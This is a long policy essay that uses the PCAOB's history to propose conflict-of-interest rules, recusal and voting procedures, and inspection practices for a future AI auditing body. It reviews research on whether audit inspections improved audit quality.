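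*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) reports that firms hired more staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, after bad inspections and then did better in later ones, but it found no significant improvement in the audits themselves. The new hires may mainly have known how to satisfy inspectors. That would be a bigger problem in AI, where a developer could learn which tests to prepare for and neglect other dangers.

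An early version of the same research suggested that most firms were not relying on a stolen list, as KPMG had. The improvement usually came the year after a hire, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, whereas a stolen list would have helped immediately. Such hiring could even make inspectors stricter, since finding more problems creates more demand for people like them. But Sweet testified that one inspector sent him a résumé and then went easy on KPMG.

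### A definition for AI, and four hard cases

On this evidence, an AI auditing body should treat current financial ties and expected jobs more strictly than past employment, as the definition below does. The definition's cut-offs are judgment calls, since no study has identified the right ones.

| Kind of tie | To whom | How large | How long it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, options or unpaid bonuses | Any frontier developer | Any amount | Until the person has sold or given them up |
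| Fees, grants or free computing | The accused or a close competitor, directly or through a body it funds | 5% of the person's income or research budget | Two years after the last payment |
| Past job or client | The accused, or its auditor if the auditor's work is at issue | Any substantial role | Three years, or permanently for matters the person worked on |
| Expected job | The accused or a close competitor | Any | From the first approach until a year after talks end |

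The same ties would count if a spouse or dependant had them. If an auditor were accused, the definition would cover ties to that auditor, its competitors and the developer whose audit was in question.

Suppose an engineer left Developer A four years ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. The old job no longer disqualifies the engineer, but the shares do, because a harsh ruling that cut A's value by 5% would cost the engineer $100,000. Under the PCAOB's approach, the engineer would have to sell, but employees of a private company can often sell only when the company allows it. Developer A could then keep a critic off the body by refusing permission. The law could require developers to permit such sales, or to buy the shares back at a recent independent valuation. A blind trust would not work, because the engineer would know that the trust held shares it couldn't sell.

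**The academic with a foundation grant.** A professor receives $300,000 a year from a foundation that gets its money from A. The university holds the money, but the professor's students and future projects depend on it. The PCAOB's code lets nonprofits pay for staff travel to educational events unless they get most of their money from audit firms, brokers or public companies. Under the 5% rule, the grant would count for a professor with a $1 million research budget but not for one with a $10 million budget. Even a large tie does not prove bias. Wayne Landsman held a professorship named after KPMG while studying the revolving door, and the published paper was less favourable to hiring former regulators than the early version.

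Suppose a board member left Developer B, a competitor of Developer A, two years ago with no shares. The member might be too harsh on A, because B may win some of A's customers if the body blocks A's next model, or too lenient, because B could face the same rule next. The PCAOB's 12-month restriction covers indirect effects on a former employer, but exempts decisions that affect it no differently from similar firms. That exemption might apply if all of A's competitors gained equally. An AI body should use the exemption only for general rules, not in disciplinary cases. A former employee with no shares in B gains nothing when B wins customers, so the definition does not count the member's past job there. It counts past jobs only at the accused or its auditor. It would count an expected job at B.

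**The evaluator who wants to slow AI.** An evaluator has signed public letters calling for slower AI development but has no money or job at stake. Holding that opinion is not a professional tie. Excluding everyone with a strong view on the pace of AI would rule out many of the people who have thought hardest about it, and would probably affect critics more often than enthusiasts. But an evaluator who had already declared that A lied about its monitoring should not judge that allegation. In 1970 a federal appeals court set aside a Federal Trade Commission decision partly because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. Stoltmann and Edwards worry that public governors who share the industry's outlook will defend the public less vigorously. The remedy for a one-sided outlook is to appoint people with different views.

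### Collin Burns and the cost of strict rules

A past job can also end an appointment when no written rule defines a disqualifying tie. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to head CAISI, its AI testing group. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned about his work for Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that Burns was still in onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall.

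Burns did have a relevant tie, because CAISI assesses Anthropic's models. The PCAOB's rule would have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic for a year, which would have been awkward for a director, but a deputy could have handled them. The reported objection was at least partly about which company he had worked for, whereas a written rule would have treated former employees of all developers alike. Fall came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so CAISI needed another director by July.

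Losing even one expert matters in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move in either direction between industry and auditing. They also want the number of auditors to grow rapidly, which cooling-off periods make harder. Even in accounting, a much larger profession, the PCAOB relies heavily on people from the firms it inspects. POGO searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found that more than 40% of the board's staff had worked for the Big Four.

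An AI body can keep most of these people by controlling what they work on. An engineer who recently left A could inspect the other developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors and consortia when one auditing organisation lacks the expertise. These arrangements would also let a group bring in someone without ties for a sensitive task. George Mason University describes fixed-term exchanges like the SEC's fellowships for accountants. These suit advisory work better than inspections, because a fellow who plans to return to a developer has a prospective job there from the first day.

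Departing staff are more likely to accept a cooling-off period if they are paid during it. The hypothetical overseer with a $200 million budget employs 150 engineers at $1 million each. If 30 of them left for developers each year and the overseer paid each one half their salary for a year of waiting, it would spend $15 million, or 7.5% of its budget. It could cut the cost by requiring the full year only of those who had seen inspection plans or unreleased tests.

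## Excluding members with ties from disciplinary votes

An auditing body can keep members with ties away from disciplinary cases in three ways. Under case-by-case recusal, members step aside only if they have a tie to someone in the case, so an employee of Developer B might still vote on charges against Developer A. Categorical exclusion bars every member with industry ties from all disciplinary votes. The body can also send its cases to a separate tribunal whose members have no part in running the auditing body.

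### Where a tied member can affect a case

Suppose inspectors report that Developer A left a cluster of machines unmonitored. The case then goes through six steps. At each one, a board member from Developer B could vote, advise the voters, or only speak in the meeting. The last column of the table gives the most a member with ties should be allowed to do at each step.

| Step | What the body decides | What a tied member may do |
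|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether to look into the report | Submit a complaint, as any outsider could |
| Investigating | Which records to demand and whom to interview | Answer investigators' technical questions in writing, without seeing the file |
| Charging | Whether the evidence justifies formal charges | Nothing |
| Hearing | What happened, and whether it broke a rule | Testify openly and take questions from both sides |
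| Sanction | Whether to fine, restrict or expel | Comment in advance on general guidelines for penalties |
| Appeal | Whether the ruling stands | Nothing |

The votes on whether to open a case and whether to bring charges need at least as much protection as the final vote. A decision not to open a case may leave nothing to appeal, and the public may never learn that there was a report, whereas a decision to let A off after a hearing leaves a record that the government supervisor can examine.

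Letting the B employee read the file is also a problem, because the file would describe how A monitors its models and where the monitoring fails, information that would be very useful to Developer B. Taking away only the employee's vote would protect the verdict but would not stop B from learning this.

### Two drafts from 2002

The SEC's plan for a Public Accountability Board (PAB) barred all accountant members from disciplinary votes but let them advise. The SEC suggested a board of nine. Accountants could hold at most a third of the seats, and never more than three. Anyone who had been an accountant, or a partner or manager at an accounting firm, within the past ten years counted towards the limit. So did retired partners still entitled to a firm's retirement benefits, however long ago they had left. The other members were "public" members.

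The public members could consult the accountants during an investigation or disciplinary case, but the accountants could not vote on whether to bring a case, what to find, or what penalty to impose. The SEC wanted a few accountants on the board because the board would take over work, such as evaluating inspection reports, from committees made up entirely of accountants. It described the voting ban as an added precaution that would give investors more confidence. That reason concerns how accountants' votes would look, and it leaves open whether accountants would have voted differently. The SEC also asked the public whether to ban consultation.

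The ban had a gap early in the process. An adverse inspection report could be grounds for charging an audit firm, and the rule did not stop accountant members from voting on whether a report should be adverse. The public members could outvote them, but an accountant who persuaded a few colleagues to soften the report might prevent a disciplinary case.

The SEC was more careful about absences. Each PAB's charter had to set a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a valid vote, that kept the public members in control. With six public members and three accountants, two public members could be absent and the other four could still win an ordinary vote four to three. If a third was absent, the accountants could force a tie, so the quorum would have had to prevent the vote.

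Two months earlier, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Corporate and Auditing Accountability, Responsibility, and Transparency Act of 2002* (2002) had included a bill with much milder rules. Its "public regulatory organization" would have had three public members and two licensed accountants with recent experience of auditing public companies. A former accountant could count as a public member after two years away from the profession, compared with ten under the SEC's plan.

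The bill's section on auditor oversight did not bar the two accountants from voting on discipline. If both opposed a sanction, all three public members would have had to support it for it to pass. The committee wanted practising accountants for their "needed expertise", since the board would often face complex and specialised issues. But the bill let the SEC add its own criteria, so the SEC could probably have barred them from these votes by rule.

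The bill required procedures for conflicts of interest "involving the public members", although the House Committee on Financial Services described the provision as covering board members in general. Read literally, the bill required no procedure for an accountant whose former firm was accused. If one public member stepped aside, the remaining two would face two accountants, who could block any sanction. The wording was probably a drafting mistake, but it shows how a recusal rule can increase the industry's influence if it applies mainly to outsiders.

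The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed neither draft. It lets the PCAOB's two accountants vote on discipline, but it requires all five members to serve full time and give up other work. Most members of the PAB would have spent only 20 to 25% of their working time on it, and an accountant member could have remained a partner in an audit firm. The SEC's voting ban therefore addressed ties that Congress prohibited outright. An AI body whose industry members kept their jobs at developers would be much more like the PAB than the PCAOB, so it would need the ban more.

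### How three regulators decide cases now

The PCAOB's board votes on whether to open a formal investigation and whether to bring charges. If the case is contested, a hearing officer hears it and issues a first decision, which the board can review before any appeal to the SEC. The board's two accountants take part unless they have a tie to that particular case.

This arrangement gives the same five people a say in both the accusation and the judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that combining the two roles is not unfair in itself. But a firm might reasonably doubt that people who approved the charges will readily admit the charges were wrong.

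FINRA gives industry members far more power over the first decision. A separate office must approve a complaint before FINRA's enforcement staff can file it. If the accused broker contests it, the case goes to a panel of one professional hearing officer and two current or retired securities industry workers. The panel decides by majority, so the two industry panelists can outvote the hearing officer. FINRA checks panelists for conflicts of interest when it picks them, and the broker can ask it to remove a panelist. Appeals go to a council with both industry and non-industry members, then to the SEC and the courts.

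FINRA's arrangement is similar in structure to the ethics committee of the accountants' old professional body, which had 16 members from the profession and five from the public, by GAO's count. But FINRA can compel its members to provide evidence, and the SEC can overturn FINRA's decisions. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can usually find two panelists who neither know the accused nor compete with it.

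At Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the executive counsel investigates an audit firm and presents the case to a separate tribunal of three or five people from outside the FRC. A lawyer chairs the tribunal, which includes members with accounting or auditing experience. People from outside the profession form the majority, so accountants cannot outvote them.

These tribunals sometimes rule against the regulator. In 2013 one fined Deloitte £14 million over its work for the carmaker MG Rover and its directors. In 2015 an appeal tribunal overturned most of the findings and cut the fine to £3 million. The result suggests that the tribunals are independent, but it came ten years after MG Rover collapsed. Although the tribunals were responsible for only part of that delay, an AI body could not wait nearly that long to decide whether a developer must monitor a cluster.

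### Five independents and four industry members

The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In this example, an AI body's board has five independent members and four industry members, and a majority of those voting can impose a sanction. The fourth column assumes that the industry members all vote against the sanction, and the last column assumes that they all vote for it, perhaps because the accused is a competitor.

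| Industry members who step aside | Votes cast | Majority | Independents needed if industry opposes | Independents needed if industry supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Two | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All four (categorical exclusion) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If all nine members vote and the four with ties oppose a sanction, a single dissenting independent can block it. Recusing the accused developer's own employee does not help, because a majority of eight is still five. Recusing a second member with ties allows the sanction to pass with one independent dissenting, and excluding all four allows it to pass with two.

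Suppose Developer A is guilty, each independent member has an 80% chance of recognising this, and each decides separately. If the industry members all vote against a sanction, it has about a 33% chance of passing if it needs all five independents' votes, 74% if it needs four, and 94% if it needs three. Real board members hear the same evidence and influence one another, so the differences between these chances would probably be smaller in practice.

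Excluding members with ties also makes it easier to punish an innocent developer. If each independent member has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a sanction, the chance of a wrongful sanction rises from about 0.03% when all five must agree to nearly 6% when three are enough. A body that finds this too high can exclude the industry members and still require four of the five independent members to agree. That would reduce the chance to 0.7%, but more guilty developers would escape sanction. A body should decide the size of the majority separately from who may vote, so that it doesn't end up with a demanding standard because some of its members are biased.

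If the body also has a quorum of five voting members and one independent is ill, categorical exclusion leaves only four people who can vote, so the body cannot act even if all four agree. An independent who sympathised with A could stop the case by staying at home. Letting the industry members vote would satisfy the quorum, but the sanction would still fail if they all opposed it, because the vote would be tied four to four.

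The best remedy is to appoint independent alternates who can fill an excluded member's place. Lowering the quorum is cheaper, but with a quorum of three and a simple majority, two people could expel a developer from the market, so the rules should also require at least three votes for any sanction. The rules should also define whether an excluded member who is in the room counts toward the quorum.

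### Whether peers make better judges

The best reason to let industry members vote is that they understand the work. An outsider may not know whether A could have monitored the cluster with the tools it had, or whether the gap was an ordinary mistake. But an industry member can explain this as a witness, and A can then hear the explanation and challenge it, which it could not do if the member gave it in a private discussion. The body can also hire specialists, as the SEC expected the PAB to do.

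Expert witnesses only partly solve the problem, because they disagree and somebody has to decide who is right. At least some of the independent members therefore need technical knowledge of their own. Thomas considers fluency in AI essential for every governor of the proposed SRO, including the independent ones.

It is less clear whether peers judge more harshly or more leniently than outsiders. In experiments, people often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more severely than an outsider who did the same thing. An engineer who has spent years making models safe may well be angrier than a lawyer at a developer that made no such effort. Professions also have a collective reputation to protect.

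Evidence from accounting suggests that professionals are lenient towards their peers. The profession's ethics body seldom acted even where the SEC had already disciplined someone, although its weak legal powers may partly explain this. Kubic and colleagues' finding that SEC accountants with a tie to a company's auditor were lenient is more relevant, but those accountants were reviewing financial statements rather than deciding disciplinary cases. Few studies directly compare peer and lay panels on similar cases, because regulators rarely assign panels at random, so it is uncertain whether outsiders would be stricter. The stronger argument for exclusion is that it removes an obvious motive to be too lenient or too harsh.

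Members who compete with the accused have a motive to be too harsh. *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) concerned an Alabama licensing board made up entirely of independent optometrists. The board was about to judge optometrists who worked for a commercial chain, and its members might have gained business by driving them out. The Supreme Court agreed that this financial interest disqualified the board. A private AI auditing body might not face the same constitutional rule, but any fair statute would include a similar one.

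Thomas expects rivalry among an SRO's members to keep them keen on enforcement. That rivalry justifies letting Developer B file a complaint about Developer A, but not giving B a vote. In the voting example, four rivals who wanted A punished would need to convince only one of the five independents. Excluding every member with ties therefore protects an accused developer from its competitors, in addition to protecting the public from members friendly to it, and developers might support the rule for that reason.

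A member who is barred from voting can still influence how the others vote. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin found in 2010 that male judges on US federal appeals panels were significantly more likely to rule for someone alleging sex discrimination when a woman sat on the panel with them. This shows that judges' votes depend partly on who else is on the panel, but those women had votes, so it doesn't show how much a non-voting adviser would matter.

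The Supreme Court took this kind of influence seriously in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). A state's chief justice had helped decide a man's case after approving, as a prosecutor, the decision to seek the death penalty against him. The Court ordered a new hearing whether or not the chief justice's vote had changed the outcome, partly because outsiders cannot know how one judge affects the others in private. The PAB's right of consultation had the same weakness. An AI body could still benefit from tied members' advice by requiring all of it to be in writing, sending copies to both sides, and keeping those members out of the room when the others deliberate.

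A separate tribunal avoids most of these difficulties, but the dispute then shifts to who should sit on it. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied arbitration between US brokerage firms and their customers, in which both sides help to select an arbitrator from a random list. The firms knew more about the candidates, so the outcomes favoured the industry. Frontier developers would appear before the tribunal repeatedly and would soon learn which members were sympathetic. Somebody independent of both the developers and the enforcement staff should assign members to cases, and the accused should be able to object to a member only by showing a specific conflict of interest.

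### A body with six developers

With about six developers as members, case-by-case recusal is almost impossible to apply sensibly. A narrow rule would remove only A's own employee, which, as the voting table shows, may not change the outcome. A broad rule would also remove anyone with a stake in a close competitor. All six developers compete, and most of their senior employees own shares or options, so the broad rule would remove every industry member from every case. The body would then be excluding industry members categorically in practice, and it would do better to adopt that as a written rule than to argue over each recusal.

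Investments between the companies also create conflicts of interest. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia in several developers. A governor from Google might want to protect Anthropic as an investment or weaken it as a competitor, and an outsider could not tell which. Thomas relies on independent governors to counter "cross-ownership voting blocs".

Thomas recommends a margin of two or three seats, which is too small for the independent governors to reliably outvote industry in disciplinary cases. If everyone votes and the industry governors all oppose a sanction, a margin of two requires every independent to support it, and a margin of three lets only one dissent, whatever the board's size. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public and 10 industry governors, a majority is 12, so one public governor voting with industry could defeat the sanction.

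The rule for tied votes also matters, because Thomas would let a developer appeal to this board. If the board must vote to uphold a fine, the 10 industry governors need only one public governor to join them, since a tie defeats the fine. If the board must vote to overturn the fine, they need two, because a tie leaves the fine in place. The second rule is better, but it is a weak substitute for excluding the industry governors from the vote.

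Case-by-case recusal would be worst for a foreign developer, which would have no seat in Thomas's SRO and so no employee on the board to recuse. On a board of five independents and four industry members, all four industry members could vote against their competitor, and they would need only one independent to form a majority.

The current proposals settle none of this. Thomas's design is the most detailed on enforcement, but it has no rule on recusal, no quorum, and no restriction on industry governors' votes when a disciplinary appeal reaches the board. It also leaves open who would settle disputes over whether a governor must step aside. Hassabis's essay has no procedure for judging a breach, so it does not reach these questions. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids them by giving emergency decisions to the Secretary of Commerce instead of a board with industry members.

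Thomas's design also gives industry a less obvious way to exert influence. Developers would lend employees to the technical committees that draft the SRO's rules. Enforcement staff would be separate from the staff who design the tests, which helps. But if enforcement staff asked a committee during a case whether a monitoring rule covered temporary clusters, an employee of Developer B could effectively decide the charges against Developer A without voting. The SRO's own staff should answer such questions and publish the answers so that they apply to every developer.

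For a body this small, the safest arrangement is to bar industry governors from all six steps, except to file complaints, testify or give written advice. The independent governors would decide whether to open a case and bring charges, and any with a tie of their own would step aside. A separate tribunal with a minority of technically trained members would hear contested cases, and appeals would go to the government supervisor rather than the board.

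The tribunal would need a deadline, perhaps 90 days for a case about a single control. Until it ruled, the supervisor could order A to monitor the unmonitored cluster. The order would be a small burden on A if the tribunal later cleared A, whereas leaving the cluster unmonitored during the case could do serious harm if A was in the wrong.

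## Whether independent inspection improved financial audits

The PCAOB has had a compulsory levy, compulsory registration and a full-time board for more than two decades, so its record is the closest available test of the overseer that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. Fairly good evidence suggests that its inspections made auditors more careful, particularly in countries where nobody had inspected them before. There is much less evidence that its published reports helped companies choose a better auditor. In its first 16 years, it seldom punished the largest audit firms for bad audits.

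### Four meanings of "effective"

An inspection regime can succeed in one sense and fail in another, and every measure of success can mislead.

| What inspection might achieve | How researchers measure it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong accounts | Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published | Companies restate only the errors that somebody finds |
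| Auditors who challenge their clients more | Adverse opinions and going-concern warnings | A nervous auditor can issue more warnings without doing more work |
| Investors who trust accounts more | Share price reactions to reported profits; the cost of raising money | Investors can trust accounts that are wrong |
| Punishment for bad auditors | The number and size of penalties | A rise may reflect worse audits or a stricter regulator |

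Good inspectors may increase restatements at first by finding errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so restatements may be a worse measure of audit quality than they seem. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, cite a study of 316 early PCAOB reports on small audit firms. In 22 of them, the inspection had led a client to correct its accounts.

### What inspectors do

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and every three years if it audits fewer. An inspection has six stages:

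1. The PCAOB tells the firm when inspectors will arrive and asks for a list of its audits, the people who worked on them, and details of its quality controls.
2. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, mostly the ones they consider risky.
3. They meet each audit team and read its working papers, usually only for the riskier parts of the audit. They check whether the team followed the auditing standards, how it handled entries that broke accounting rules, and whether it was independent of the client.
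4. They examine how the firm runs itself, including how it pays and promotes partners, which clients it accepts, and how it looks for its own mistakes.
5. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it. The board can then change the findings, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the final version before publication.
6. The PCAOB publishes the defects it found in individual audits, without naming the clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps criticism of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

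Part I.A of a PCAOB inspection report lists the most serious findings about individual audits. A finding there means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the opinion may still have been correct. If the PCAOB inspected AI auditors in the same way, an auditor who stated without evidence that a developer monitored every cluster of machines would receive a Part I.A finding, even if the statement was true.

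Inspectors examined 312 audits at the six largest US firms in 2025 and found Part I.A deficiencies in about 40. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, counts only one restatement. This suggests that those companies' accounts were mostly accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the audits were sound, because a careless audit of accurate accounts would not lead to a restatement.

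### What the deficiency rate measures

The deficiency rate is the number of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding, divided by the number of audits inspected. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
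| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years are inspection years, and the PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) of 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Smaller firms do much worse. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate at 61% for US firms that it inspects every three years and that don't belong to a global network.

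None of these figures estimates the share of all audits that are defective, because inspectors pick only some of their sample at random. They choose the rest based on factors such as the client's industry and size and the audit firm's past results. Changing how they select audits can change the rate of defective audits they find, even if audit quality stays the same.

Suppose a firm performs 100 risky audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 900 ordinary ones, of which 5% are deficient. Its overall deficiency rate is 7.5%. If inspectors examine 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones, they should expect to find deficiencies in about 25% of them. If they examine 20 risky audits and 44 ordinary ones the next year, they should expect about 13%. The measured rate would fall by about half even though the firm's audits had not improved.

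The rate also depends on what inspectors look for. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. DeFond and Lennox (*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, 2015) calculated that the average share of inspected Big Four audits with a deficiency in this area then rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 32.7% in 2013. The firms' work is very unlikely to have become eight times worse in three years.

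EY's rate has varied almost as widely. It rose from 15.4% in 2020 (Compliance Week) to 46.3% in 2022 (Brasseur, 2024), then fell to 5% in 2025. EY attributes the latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that better audits probably don't explain the whole improvement. It calculates a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that the Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% by luck, and the trend since 2022 pointed to 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement in 2024 but none alongside the 2025 results. The four firms' reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the board may have removed findings after firms complained.

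The calculation rules out luck, but a change in the choice of audits could still have contributed. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential. An AI overseer could make its figures much easier to interpret by reporting results from a random sample separately and publishing how many of its inspectors' findings the board removed.

### Auditors in countries that blocked inspectors

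Every US firm that audits public companies faces inspection, so a study of American audits has no uninspected group for comparison. Some foreign auditors provide one because their governments, like China's until 2022, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not, all with clients on US exchanges. The auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. Both groups of companies had to follow US securities law, so the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably doesn't explain these differences. However, a government that turns inspectors away may also make it harder for auditors to criticise powerful companies, which would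 produce a similar difference.

Investors seem to have valued the access. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* (2020) makes a similar comparison and links the access to a lower cost of raising money from shareholders and to better forecasts by analysts. The effect on that cost was weaker for companies that were already well governed.

*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. It found that audit quality improved after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that inspectors might come. For a registry of AI auditors like California's, where the state can investigate complaints, routine inspections would probably achieve more than waiting for somebody to complain.

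*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019) found that after their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, foreign companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, which suggests that adding a second inspector matters less. The effect on financing was also stronger in countries with little corruption and a strong rule of law, so inspection seems to have complemented good courts rather than replaced them.

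*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015), an earlier draft, compares companies within the same country, which is more convincing than comparing countries. It matches companies whose auditor the PCAOB had inspected with similar companies whose auditor had no SEC-registered clients and so faced no inspection. None of the companies was itself subject to US regulation.

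The draft also compares what happened after an inspection with what happened after the PCAOB published its report, an average of 863 days later in the draft's sample. Companies' accounts became more reliable soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment did not change until publication. Long-term debt then grew by 11.5%, from about 8% of assets to 8.9%. Lenders apparently responded little to better accounts until they learned of the inspection. Shroff cautions that effects this large are unlikely at American companies.

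### Audits of internal controls in the United States

DeFond and Lennox studied American firms without an uninspected group by comparing what inspectors wrote about each firm, since some firms received much more criticism than others. The published version of their paper, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), notes that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved US audits.

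US law requires auditors of larger public companies to give an opinion on the companies' internal controls. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a material weakness. The 2015 draft covers 13,933 of these opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013. It tests whether an audit firm issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had found more problems with its audits of internal controls. The statistical model compares each audit firm with its own record and accounts for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

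The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a report with a low deficiency rate (10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with a high rate (90th percentile), a difference of 32 adverse opinions per 1,000 clients.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors issued more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. Inspectors never criticised an audit firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion, only for testing controls badly or misjudging the weaknesses it found. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better reports at their next inspection. The additional adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, and those companies probably did have weak controls.

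The improvement started from a very low level, though. Among Big Four clients whose accounts later needed correction, only 3.8% had received an adverse opinion on their controls for 2010. The share rose to 9.0% for 2013, still less than half the 2005 share of 19.9%. Even after inspectors had focused on this problem for several years, auditors approved the controls at more than nine in ten of these companies.

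### Investors, clients and the published reports

Investors who trust a company's accounts should react more strongly when its profits differ from what they expected. Economists measure this reaction with the earnings response coefficient, which is the change in share price divided by the unexpected profit per share. If profits are 10 cents a share above expectations and the share price rises by 20 cents, the coefficient is two. A rise of 30 cents would make it three, which would suggest that investors trust the figures more.

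Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used this ratio in their 2020 paper *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. The PCAOB began inspecting audit firms at different times, and most foreign firms later than most American ones, so they could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not yet been. Share prices responded more strongly to surprises in profits after the auditor had been inspected, a pattern that a reform affecting every company at once could not easily produce.

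Companies choosing an auditor found PCAOB inspection reports less useful than reports from the profession's old peer review system. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 early PCAOB reports, which listed 731 weaknesses. Audit firms neither lost market share after bad reports nor gained it after good ones, even after adjusting for the number of weaknesses that each firm's size and history would predict. Under peer review, clients had left firms with bad reports.

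Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to what each report disclosed. Unlike a peer review report, a PCAOB report gives no overall grade, and its criticism of quality controls usually stays confidential. Clients had valued peer review reports mainly for the information that PCAOB reports leave out.

The PCAOB reports may still have been more accurate than peer review reports. Lennox and Pittman cite research by Gunny and Zhang, which found that companies' reported profits were less reliable where PCAOB inspectors had reported violations of accounting rules. Peer review reports showed no significant link to the reliability of profits.

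Peer review also let audit firms choose their reviewers, and firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a bad report. Some may have been looking for a more lenient reviewer, though others may have switched for innocent reasons. Firms cannot choose their PCAOB inspectors, and the switching under peer review supports that rule. An AI overseer could keep independent inspectors, bring back the overall grade, and publish serious criticism of an auditor's quality controls once any security problem had been fixed.

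### Separating inspection from the other changes of 2002

A simple comparison of American audits before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of inspection, because other things changed at the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell, gave independent directors the choice of auditor, and required audits of internal controls. Arthur Andersen's collapse that year gave other firms a strong reason to be careful, and some of the weakest small auditors left the market. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2011 study by Carcello and colleagues, which found that Big Four clients' profits relied less on unusual accounting estimates after inspections. Inspection could explain that result, but so could several of the other changes.

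The later studies deal with this better. Andersen's collapse cannot explain why, between 2010 and 2013, one American firm changed its behaviour more than another after a critical report. US law also cannot directly explain improvements at foreign companies outside its reach. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out, because a bad inspection report may make an auditor worry about being sued. In that case, inspection would still have caused the improvement, but an overseer might achieve less in a field where victims could rarely sue the auditor, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

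None of these studies isolates the effects of the design choices that a new AI body would have to make. The PCAOB's secure funding, compulsory registration and full-time board were introduced together. Lamoreaux compared auditors that inspectors could reach with auditors they could not, and Shroff's draft compared inspected auditors with uninspected ones. Neither compared the PCAOB with an inspectorate that had the same powers but voluntary funding, or with one whose disciplinary votes included working accountants. An inspectorate funded by voluntary dues might have improved audits just as much with its first inspections and then treated its largest contributor leniently, and these studies would not have detected the difference.

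Lawmakers can therefore cite this research to support routine outside inspection, but they need other reasons for a compulsory levy or a ban on votes by industry members. One such reason is that accountants, under their old system, refused to pay for an investigation in 2000.

### Few penalties for large firms

Between 2003 and 2019, PCAOB inspection reports cited 808 audits by the US Big Four that were too flawed to support the auditor's opinion. Over the same period, the board brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees, involving 21 audits. It fined the firms a total of $6.5 million, according to POGO's *What the U.K. Can Learn from the U.S. Experience with Audit Reform*. It fined individuals another $410,000, including $85,000 that a court later overturned.

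That works out to about $8,000 in fines on the firms for each defective audit inspectors found. Companies paid the Big Four $13.6 billion in audit and related fees in the 2018 financial year alone.

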